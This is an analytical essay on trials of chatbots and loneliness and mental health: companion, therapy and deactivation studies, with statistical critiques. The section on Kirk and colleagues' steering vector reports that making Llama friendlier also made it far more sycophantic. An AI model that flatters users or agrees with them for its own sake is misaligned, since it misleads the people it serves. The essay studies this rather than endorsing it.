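Both versions of the paper report that longer use was associated with worse scores, and this finding got much of the press attention. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang cautions against overinterpreting it.

That caution is right, because the trial randomly assigned participants to a chatbot but let them choose how long to use it. The link between time spent and loneliness is therefore as open to confounding as the links found in the cohort studies.

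An analyst could instead study how much each person's loneliness changed, without adjusting for where it started, but whether that helps depends on why the heavy users were lonelier to begin with. If they were having a bad few weeks when the trial started, their scores would tend to improve without any help. A one-point gap at the start of this trial shrank to about 0.88 points by the end, so a group that started half a point lonelier because of a bad patch would improve by about 0.06 points more than everyone else, and an analyst studying change would mistake this for a benefit of the chatbot. If the heavy users were lonely by temperament, their scores wouldn't drift back, and the analysis of change would be fine. But an analyst who adjusted for a noisy starting score would find them lonelier than expected at the end and mistake this for harm from the chatbot.

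To test the effect of daily chatting time, researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot for either five or thirty minutes a day, then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who ignored the instruction.

### Making a chatbot friendlier by degrees

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behavior much more finely. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces its next word. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and trained a second list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the activations at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. If $h$ is the original activations and $v$ is the vector, the model continues its calculation with

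$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The trial set the multiplier $\lambda$ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with higher values making the chatbot act more like a friend. At 1, the chatbot joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and treated the conversation as a growing friendship. At −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 it was ordinary Llama.

Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can undo them. In simulations where users asked the chatbot to change its style halfway through, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while Llama with the vector applied strongly shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Without this stability, trial participants who disliked their assigned chatbot might turn it into the other one. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that the chatbot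 seemed steadily friendlier as $\lambda$ rose, with little loss of coherence.

The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% between $\lambda = -1.5$ and $\lambda = 1.5$, a somewhat wider range than the trial used. People with a friendlier chatbot therefore also had one that agreed with them more. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that sycophancy may have effects of its own, so we can't tell from Kirk and colleagues' results how much of any effect came from warmth and how much from agreement.

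The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to either discuss their emotional and personal life or debate UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. About 91% of the people who had at least one conversation completed the final session, and dropout didn't differ between conditions, so it is much less of a worry here than in most of this research.

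After four weeks, people with friendlier chatbots ($\lambda$ above zero) and people with colder ones ($\lambda$ below zero) had the same emotional health on average, with a difference of 0.00 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). Giving the chatbot a memory made no detectable difference to either.

People with friendlier chatbots did feel differently about them. On scales from 0 to 100, they were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, felt 10 points better understood, and were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. They also rated the chatbot 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend.

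Friendlier chatbots lost some of their appeal over time. In the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder ones more engaging. Friendlier chatbots also left people in a better mood right after a chat, by about 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

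Engagement and attachment both peaked at a friendliness setting of around $\lambda = 0.5$, and people seem to have found the highest setting too friendly. The researchers scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to $\lambda = 0.28$, with friendliness rising each year. If that estimate is right, ordinary assistants are already getting close to the level of friendliness that produced the most attachment.

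### How worrying is the 23%?

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of "dependency formation", their term for liking the chatbot less over time while growing sadder about parting from it. The figure covers everyone in the four-week trial, including those who debated policy with the coldest chatbot.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
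| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Based on the row and column totals, liking fell for about 41% of people and sadness rose for about 68%. If the two trends were unrelated, we would expect $0.41 \times 0.68$, or 28%, to show both. Liking and sadness mostly moved together, and the actual share of people with this worrying combination was lower than 28%.

The rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week. People were asked whether they felt sad that their conversations were finished "this week", but in the last week the conversations were ending permanently, so some of the increase may be ordinary sadness at saying goodbye.

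Comparisons between the groups are more persuasive, because everyone answered the same questions and went through a final week. The one extra case for every 23 people given a friendlier chatbot is a difference of about 4 percentage points. The gap was about 9 points between people given a friendly chatbot and personal topics, the combination closest to real companionship, and people given a cold chatbot and politics. So the chatbot's design probably affects how many people show this pattern, but 23% is a poor estimate of how many were becoming dependent.

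The researchers also tested attachment through behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Staying took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% stayed. Those who stayed had reported more sadness at parting than those who left (66 points against 36), which suggests that the questionnaire measured real attachment.

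But the average difference between friendly and cold chatbots on this test was not significant, because people said goodbye most often to the moderately friendly chatbot and also fairly often to the coldest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% ended up feeling more negative about it, compared with 2% to 4% for the other settings.

Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long study with a second study, in which 1,506 other people had a single session. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. The share of people who said goodbye less than doubled: if it was 44% after a month, it would have been about 28% after one session. Participants may have chosen a study without knowing what it would involve, but they weren't randomly assigned to one, and people who stick with a month of daily conversations may be unusually patient with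 chatbots.

### What a precise zero leaves open

The interval of −0.05 to 0.05 SD for emotional health is among the narrowest in research on chatbots, and it would be easy to quote it as evidence that chatbots don't affect mental health. Let $E_F$ be the effect of a month with a friendly chatbot compared with a month without any, and let $E_C$ be the same for a cold one. The trial estimated

$$E_F - E_C \approx 0$$

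The difference between two chatbots' effects on emotional health is zero if neither has an effect, if both improve it by 0.3 SD, or if both damage it by 0.3 SD. Enrolling a million people would narrow the confidence interval around that difference but wouldn't rule out any of these possibilities.

The one-session study gives a rough idea of which is right, because its participants had no more conversations in the study for the next four weeks. Compared with them, people who discussed their personal lives for a month had almost the same emotional health (0.01 SD better, interval −0.04 to 0.07), while people who debated policy were 0.09 SD better off. The paper's interval for the second figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that it must be a misprint.

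Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, because people who had them did no worse than people who had almost no conversations. That's possible, but the conclusion rests on the comparison that wasn't randomized. Suppose people who complete a month of daily sessions would have improved by 0.05 SD more than the others anyway, a difference too small for anyone to notice. Subtracting this bias would leave a benefit of 0.04 SD for political debate and a harm of 0.04 SD for emotional conversation.

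The comparison between topics was randomized, so it is more reliable. People assigned to personal topics had slightly worse emotional health after a month than people assigned to politics (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). The difference is tiny, but it goes against the idea that confiding in a general-purpose chatbot every day is generally good for people. One explanation is that people who spend ten minutes a day going over their problems notice them more when they answer a questionnaire. Another is that people enjoy debating policy with a patient opponent.

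### Word games and diaries

Other trials include a group without a chatbot, and usually give it another activity that takes the same time.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Word games seem a sensible comparison because they take up the same time and are somewhat entertaining, but involve no conversation. The study tests whether chatbots displace friendships about as directly as any of these trials, and it found no sign that they do when used for ten minutes a day.

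With 183 people, however, the test is weak. If scores at the start and end correlate at 0.8, the confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 0.17 SD either way. A harm of 0.1 SD, which is large enough to matter across a population, could easily go undetected.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. They interpret this causally: a desire for connection leads people to humanize the chatbot, which then changes their social lives. But the study randomly assigned only whether people used the chatbot, not how much they wanted connection or how humanlike they found it. People who are inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may also be inclined to say that it changed them, and asking people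 how much something affected them doesn't measure whether it did. To test the causal explanation, researchers could assign people to chatbots that seem more or less humanlike, as Kirk and colleagues did.

A diary is a tougher comparison than a word game, because writing about the day may be good for people. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked students in Singapore to talk to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes an evening for five evenings, and to keep a diary for another five. The order was random, with a two-day break between the two tasks. Participants reported higher self-esteem after the diary week than after the ChatGPT week. After the ChatGPT week, they also saw the technology as more empathetic and more alive.

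When the same people do both activities, each person serves as their own comparison, so the study needs fewer participants. If scores from the two weeks have a correlation of 0.8, the 52 students in this study would provide about as much precision as 187 people split into two groups and measured before and after.

The self-esteem result is still fragile. Ho and colleagues took no measurements at the start, so we can't tell whether the diary raised self-esteem or ChatGPT lowered it, and only the second would be a reason to worry about ChatGPT. Self-esteem was also one of about ten exploratory measures of wellbeing, including loneliness, stress and sleep. With ten unrelated measures, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. Finally, 21 of the 73 students who attended the briefing later withdrew or failed to follow the instructions, so the results describe people who will write or chat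 on schedule every evening and send in a screenshot as proof.

Researchers can also compare a chatbot with existing help. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* covers a study in which people who used Replika were less lonely than people who received campus support, after one, three and five months. A difference lasting five months would be impressive next to the null results from shorter trials, but it is as strong as evidence from a randomized trial only if participants were randomly assigned to Replika or campus support. Disappointment could also widen the gap if people joined a study of a new app and then received services their university already offered.

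### A random classmate

Dunn and colleagues compared chatting with a chatbot, chatting with another student and keeping a diary in a two-week trial of nearly 300 first-semester students at a Canadian university. Only the students paired with another student became clearly less lonely. As Metko explains in the newsletter BrainPost, every group used the messaging platform Discord, even the students keeping a diary, so using an app couldn't account for any difference. The chatbot, called Sam, was supposed to have the qualities of an ideal supportive friend. The researchers told it to "listen actively and show empathy", 404 Media reports, but let the human pairs write whatever they liked. Students in both the chatbot and human-pair groups sent eight to ten messages a day.

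The trial shows that a new acquaintance works better than a chatbot, which is the useful comparison for a university deciding how to help its first-year students. It doesn't show that a mediocre human listener is better than an excellent artificial one. The amount of chatting can't explain the result, because it was about the same in both groups, but the human pairs had also met in person at the beginning. In the first weeks at a new university, meeting someone who might say hello in the cafeteria could matter more than anything in the messages. The trial also provides less evidence about students who need to talk late at night, when an acquaintance is asleep.

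We should also be careful with the finding that Sam did no better than a diary. With about 100 students in each group, the interval would again extend roughly 0.17 SD either way, even after adjusting for starting scores. Students in pairs also affect each other's results. If two of them get along, both become less lonely, so 50 pairs provide less information than 100 separate people. An analysis that ignores this will make the benefit of a human partner look more certain than it is.

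In other experiments, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness by about as much as a conversation with another person, and by more than watching videos did. Over a week of daily conversations, the companion kept reducing loneliness. De Freitas became interested in the question in 2022, after investors in Replika said that reducing loneliness was one of the app's main features. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he built a caring chatbot from GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, talked to it for 15 minutes a day and was struck that he felt better.

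The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, even though the human partner did better than the chatbot in one and only equally well in the other. A single chat with a stranger leaves out nearly everything that makes a classmate valuable, such as the chance of seeing them again, so it isn't surprising that a language model can match a stranger's few minutes of friendly text.

### A few hours of conversation

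All of these trials assigned very little chatbot use. The figures in the table's last column are rough calculations, except in the row for Kirk and colleagues, who report their interval.

| Trial | Comparator | Total time assigned or used | Interval either side of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice against text | About 2.5 hours over 4 weeks | 0.07 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly against cold | 1.7 to 3.3 hours over 4 weeks | 0.05 SD |
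| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 3.5 hours over 3 weeks | 0.17 SD |
| Dunn and colleagues | Diary or another student | 110 to 140 messages over 2 weeks | 0.17 SD |
| Ho and colleagues | Diary | At least 25 minutes over 5 days | 0.17 SD |

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening would pass the largest of these totals on the fourth day. Nobody knows how effects grow with daily use, but if they grow in proportion to it, an interval of 0.17 SD either way at ten minutes a day would become about 1 SD either way at an hour a day, wide enough to include almost any effect people have hoped for or feared.

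The trials with the narrowest confidence intervals compared chatbots with other chatbots. The trials that compared chatbots with something else are small. This is partly because of money and partly because of convenience, since a company or laboratory that has a chatbot can produce nine versions of it more easily than it can recruit several hundred strangers for participants to befriend.

Most participants weren't especially lonely, since a sample that matches the census consists mainly of people with friends and families. A chatbot could therefore do little to reduce their loneliness. A benefit of 0.3 SD for the loneliest tenth of the sample would add only 0.03 SD to the average.

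### Can a chatbot help tonight and make no difference after a month?

People feel better after talking to a chatbot, but several weeks of use leave their average scores about where they would have been anyway. These findings are consistent if the relief fades within hours.

Suppose a conversation reduces loneliness by 0.5 SD, and half of the remaining relief disappears every three hours. By the same time the next day only 0.002 SD is left. With one conversation a day, the average relief across the whole 24 hours is

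$$\frac{1}{24}\int_0^\infty 0.5 \times 2^{-t/3}\,dt = \frac{0.5 \times 3}{24\ln 2} \approx 0.09 \text{ SD}$$

An experiment that measured people just after the conversation would find a large effect. On a questionnaire about how people feel in general, the effect could be 0.09 SD at most, which a trial of 183 people would usually miss. The three-hour figure is a guess, but researchers could measure it by asking people how lonely they feel at several points in the day.

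Kirk and colleagues found both the brief improvement and the lack of lasting benefit in a single trial. Different comparison activities account for some of the remaining difference between studies. De Freitas and colleagues compared the chatbot with watching videos, which may do less for loneliness than keeping a diary, the comparison Dunn and colleagues used.

The longer trials count against the idea that each conversation leaves a small, lasting benefit and that these benefits add up. If every chat permanently reduced loneliness by 0.02 SD, the 21 daily chats in Guingrich and Graziano's trial would have reduced it by about 0.4 SD, and even their small sample would probably have been enough to detect that. Likewise, if ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot made people lastingly lonelier by 0.02 SD with each chat, three weeks should have been long enough to see it.

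## Do benefits from chatbots built for treatment carry over to ordinary use?

Trials of chatbots built to treat distress have found larger benefits than trials of companion chatbots or general-purpose assistants. The best-known trial tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth College laboratory has been developing since 2019. Its 210 participants had major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder (Dartmouth, *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, 2026). The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

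Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. These figures compare users with themselves at the start, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. Comparison with a waiting list is better evidence, and Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that users improved significantly more than people on the list. The difference remained at eight weeks, a month after the daily prompts to use the app stopped.

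About 95% of participants with access to Therabot tried it, and they averaged just over six hours of use. That is nearly twice the time that Guingrich and Graziano assigned their participants to spend with a companion chatbot.

### A wellbeing app for students

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot meant to prevent distress. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US campuses to use an app called Flourish for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks students how they feel and suggests activities such as complimenting someone or taking a walk. Dropout was similar in the two groups, with 74% of the app group and 70% of the waiting list completing the final survey.

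Positive mood, belonging and resilience improved more among students with the app, and their loneliness fell faster. Their mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of wellbeing) held steady while the other group's declined. But the app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative mood. The researchers hadn't selected students for being unwell, so many may have had few symptoms to begin with.

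The benefits were small. At the end of the six weeks, positive mood was 0.33 SD higher in the app group, but that gap includes any difference at the start. The trend over the six weeks implies the app added about 0.2 SD. For six of the eight main wellbeing outcomes, the p-value for this kind of trend was between 0.02 and 0.04, and none stays significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Results that all point the same way are still some evidence of a benefit, but weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because someone in a good mood will probably rate most aspects of life more highly.

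### Why waiting lists make effects look larger

Suppose that over a month, depression scores fall by five points among people who get a chatbot, four among people who get a self-help workbook and two among people on a waiting list. The chatbot's effect is three points compared with the waiting list but only one compared with the workbook. An active control such as the workbook gives people something to do and a reason to hope, which a waiting list does not.

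Waiting can also make people do worse than they would have outside the trial. Someone who expects to get an app in four weeks may put off calling a therapist. If the waiting group would have improved by three points outside the trial, the chatbot's benefit over ordinary life is two points, and the trial has overstated it by 50%.

A comparison with no treatment still matters, because many people have no treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes an estimate of 1,600 US patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For untreated people, hope and attention are part of what a chatbot offers, though a diary or workbook might offer them too.

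Meta-analyses, which pool results from many trials, give mixed evidence on how much it matters what a chatbot is compared with. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pools 29 trials of chatbots that use cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students, and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers CBT chatbots that use AI. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 20 trials of generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

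| Review | Comparison | Fall in depression (SD) | Fall in anxiety (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | CBT chatbot against a waiting list or no treatment | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Gong and colleagues | CBT chatbot against an active control | 0.60 | 0.18, not significant |
| *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents* | Chatbot against little or no treatment | 0.41 | 0.44 |
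| *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents* | Chatbot against another conversational program | −0.17, not significant | Not significant |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | AI-based CBT chatbot against any control | 0.40 | 0.03, not significant |
| Yesil | Generative AI against any control | 0.21 | 0.14, not significant |

In the student review, the benefit disappears when the control group also has a program to talk to, but that result comes from only two comparisons, and its interval is more than one SD wide. For depression, Gong and colleagues found a slightly larger effect against active controls, the opposite of what we would expect, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their active controls also ranged from other treatments to usual care, and the trials that used them may have tested better chatbots. Only a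 trial with both a waiting list and an active control can show how much a waiting list inflates the result.

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* describes a 2025 trial in Israel in which researchers assigned distressed university students to 12 weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to cover the same trial, reports that platform users did better than the waiting list on depression, anxiety, wellbeing and life satisfaction, and better than group therapy on all of these except depression. Among students who started above the cut-off for anxiety, 56.5% of those using the platform finished below it, compared with 10.4% of those in group therapy. The gap is large, but 10.4% is so low that the group therapy may simply have been poor at treating anxiety.

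The size of the benefit also depends on the kind of chatbot and when researchers measure it. Sixteen of the 29 chatbots in Gong and colleagues' review followed fixed rules, so its overall figure for depression, 0.55 SD, is a poor guide to the effect of open-ended conversation with a language model. That effect shrank to 0.32 SD at later follow-ups. The generative AI review found a smaller benefit, and Yesil reports that a more cautious calculation widened its interval to include zero. Fourteen of that review's 20 trials had a high risk of bias. In a longer study, a generative chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year, according to Yesil's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026).

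### When users improve and nobody is in a control group

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They answered questions in the app when they joined and again four weeks later. Their average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10. They also reported better sleep, more satisfying relationships and more days out of the house. The gains ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations, about the size of the benefit in many randomized trials, but this study had no control group.

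People often sign up for a mental health app when they feel unusually bad. Part of an unusually low score is temporary, so the next score tends to be closer to average even if nothing has helped. This is called regression to the mean. If a group has an average score of $x$ because its members joined when their scores were low, and the population they come from averages $m$, we would expect their average to rise by

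$$(1-r)(m-x)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two scores four weeks apart. Among Ash users, $r$ was about 0.53 for life satisfaction. Van Swearingen and colleagues cite an international average of 6.7, but people who seek out Ash are probably less satisfied than that in normal times. If $m$ is 6.0, the expected rise is $0.47 \times 1.04$, or 0.49 points, almost exactly what happened. If $m$ is 5.5, regression accounts for about half of the rise. Nobody knows the right value, so the data fit a useful chatbot and a useless one.

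Natural recovery can also produce the same pattern, because the problem itself goes away. A woman who installs Ash the week after a breakup will probably be sleeping better a month later. Everyone in the study joined between January and June, so for users in the northern hemisphere, warmer weather might explain some of the extra days out of the house.

The study also left out everyone who didn't answer the second set of questions. If people who got worse were less likely to answer, the remaining users would show an average gain even if Ash did nothing. Losing people who felt better and deleted the app would bias the result the other way. The participants were also unusually frequent users, averaging 17.7 days of use out of 28, compared with 12.4 in a random sample of users still active in the fourth week.

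Within the study, people who used Ash on more days improved more. Ten extra days of use were associated with about 0.27 extra points of life satisfaction, but days of use explained only about 1% of the variation that remained after adjusting for starting scores. Improvement may also have led to more use, since people may find it easier to keep opening the app every day when their mood is lifting than when they are becoming depressed.

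Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge possible regression to the mean and natural recovery, and say they can't attribute the changes to Ash. They also suggest that encouraging people to return regularly may help them more than encouraging long conversations, but that advice makes sense only if returning causes the improvement.

### When developers test their own chatbots

Slingshot AI would also benefit from users returning regularly. Two of the study's four authors work for the company, a third received a stipend from it, and the fourth discloses compensation or funding from it. Two of the Flourish trial's authors are employees and directors of the company behind the app, and a third, Julian De Freitas, is an adviser and shareholder. Dartmouth College funded the Therabot trial, and two of the researchers have since founded a company to bring Therabot to market.

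These ties don't imply that anyone falsified anything. Developers more commonly influence findings by choosing what to compare their product with, which outcomes to measure and whether to publish a disappointing result. Cachia and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, released their data and left recruitment and data collection to colleagues with no stake in the company. Those precautions make it harder to tailor the analysis to the results, but they can't make up for a comparison that is easy to beat. Some developers choose a harder one. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026), McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, a team that includes Limbic staff, tested the company's app against a standard workbook.

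### ChatGPT in the role of therapist

The most direct test of whether treatment benefits carry over is a trial that compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to nine sessions with a therapy app called ChatMind, nine conversations with ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone. After three weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen 2.7 points more with ChatMind (0.47 SD) and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (0.44 SD) than with questionnaires alone. Kounali and colleagues estimate that many patients would notice a change of that size.

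The two chatbots differed by only 0.2 points, but the interval ran from 2.6 points in favor of ChatMind to 2.2 in favor of ChatGPT. The trial could therefore have missed a difference between the chatbots nearly as large as the benefit of either one, so it is weak evidence that a general-purpose assistant works as well as a specialized one.

The benefit is also uncertain. Between 37% and 52% of participants dropped out, depending on which of the paper's figures we use. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on scores from a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and wellbeing. ChatMind's PHQ-9 result passed the correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046) only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. The ChatGPT result came from an exploratory analysis with no such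 correction.

Kuta and colleagues also didn't study ordinary use. They told people to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot, for at least ten minutes three times a week, and sent reminders. In the much larger trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed their personal lives with a chatbot for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. If confiding in a chatbot reliably reduced depression by 0.44 SD, the people who confided should have ended up with clearly better emotional health, unless debating policy also reduces depression. Expectations could explain the conflict, because Kuta's participants knew whether they had been given help, whereas everyone in Kirk's trial had a chatbot.

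### What treatment provides that ordinary use may not

The strongest reason to expect some carry-over is that both kinds of chatbot often use the same underlying technology. Flourish ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and Kuta's ChatGPT users also talked to GPT-4o. If people benefit from putting a problem into words and getting a calm reply, they can do both with an ordinary assistant.

But the benefit may come from the exercises rather than the chatbot. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,936 people had a conversation with one of four structured wellbeing chatbots or a neutral control. The structured conversations, on subjects such as gratitude and meaning, improved mood and life satisfaction in the short term. In two other studies it reviews, people felt about the same after gratitude or self-affirmation exercises whether or not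 they used a chatbot. Someone who complains to ChatGPT about his boss may get a sympathetic reply without doing such an exercise.

The users differ too. Many people in the Therabot trial had a diagnosed disorder and plenty of room to improve, and all of them had signed up for help. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that people often talk to an everyday chatbot about their distress without first choosing a treatment. It adds that people use self-directed mental health programs much less in real life than in trials, so even a treatment chatbot may do less good once researchers stop sending reminders.

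Staff also monitored Therabot users. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, or about once for every four people with access. The trial therefore measured the effect of a chatbot supervised by staff. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous in a crisis without a clinician's oversight.

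The case for carry-over is weakest for companion chatbots. A treatment succeeds when the patient gets better and no longer needs it, whereas a companion app usually earns more when people keep using it. Flourish encourages students to talk to their friends, which a companion chatbot has no built-in reason to do. Heinz and colleagues wrote that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Li and colleagues graded evidence separately for each type of chatbot so that readers would not apply treatment results uncritically to companions. The treatment trials show that conversations with software can help some distressed people for a few weeks, but a companion chatbot's maker would still have to show that its product helps its own users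 for as long as they use it.

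## What happens when established users give up AI assistants

A trial that assigns people to start using a chatbot needs participants who don't already use one. Such people are becoming scarcer and tend to be older, and some have decided they don't want a chatbot. Even with willing participants, the trial can only measure the first weeks of use.

In a deactivation trial, researchers pay a random group of existing users to stop using AI assistants. Dora Zhao of Stanford told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that her team chose this design because many experiments had already introduced people to AI but few had looked at sustained use.

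### What researchers learned from Facebook and Instagram

Economists had already used the method on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) assigned users to give up Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with family and friends and more time watching TV alone. Their wellbeing rose, and they used Facebook much less after the trial.

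*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger trial, which two of the same researchers helped lead before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone had signed up for a break, the two groups were less likely to differ in their expectations or their willingness to answer surveys.

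Giving up Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD. Giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the planned correction for 61 outcomes, many of them political. Seven earlier trials of social media breaks found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. The new trial's estimates were roughly half that or less, and it was about 20 times the size of the largest earlier trial.

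Some participants also let the researchers track their phones. About three-quarters of the time they saved by leaving Facebook went to other apps, as did all the time saved by leaving Instagram. Participants in the 2018 trial had reported a larger shift to offline activities, but they were relying on memory. A trial that uses self-reports may therefore overestimate how much of the saved time people spent with others.

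### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues borrowed the design for their trial of 625 American ChatGPT users, which ran from May to July 2026. They assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

Everyone installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI services. The extension also checked their ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Participants answered five surveys, the first before the break, and 11 short daily ones about their mood, work and company. A final survey followed two weeks after the break ended. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group.

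| Outcome | Difference (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person interactions | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Number of people met, from daily surveys | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing, from daily surveys | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |

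According to the abstract, the break increased the time people spent socializing, but the average increase wasn't statistically significant. The gap between the groups widened by 0.024 SD a day, which was statistically significant. If it widened steadily, it grew from about zero at the start to about 0.3 SD by the end, as we might expect if people took some days to find other ways of getting things done.

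The trial detected no change in emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. Two weeks after the break, the interval for the effect on emotional state ran from about −0.07 to 0.22 SD, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.06 SD. The result therefore doesn't show that AI assistants are less harmful to people's moods than Facebook.

### Could the people who left explain the result?

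In the two-week group, 85.9% of people completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues handled the missing answers with a method that assumes they are "missing at random", meaning that people who left would have changed about as much as people who stayed and had given similar answers up to that point. The assumption would fail if, for example, people in the one-day group stopped answering surveys because their social lives had suddenly picked up. The one-day group would then look lonelier than it was, and the break would look more helpful than it was.

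Allcott and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem, with a gap of about two percentage points. As one check, they calculated Lee bounds, which show how far dropout could have distorted a result in the worst case. The method assumes only that being assigned the longer break didn't make anyone more likely to quit the study.

By this reasoning, about 36 of the 263 people who finished the AI trial in the two-week group would have left if they had been in the other group. Nobody knows which 36, so an analyst can estimate the effect twice, first without the 36 whose loneliness fell the most and then without the 36 whose loneliness fell the least. The true effect on people who would have stayed in either group should lie between the two estimates, apart from random error.

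Suppose changes in loneliness follow a bell curve, and scores are as stable as they were in Fang and colleagues' trial. The changes then have a spread of about 0.49 SD, and removing 13.6% of people from one end moves the average by

$$0.49 \times \frac{\phi(1.10)}{0.864} \approx 0.12 \text{ SD}$$

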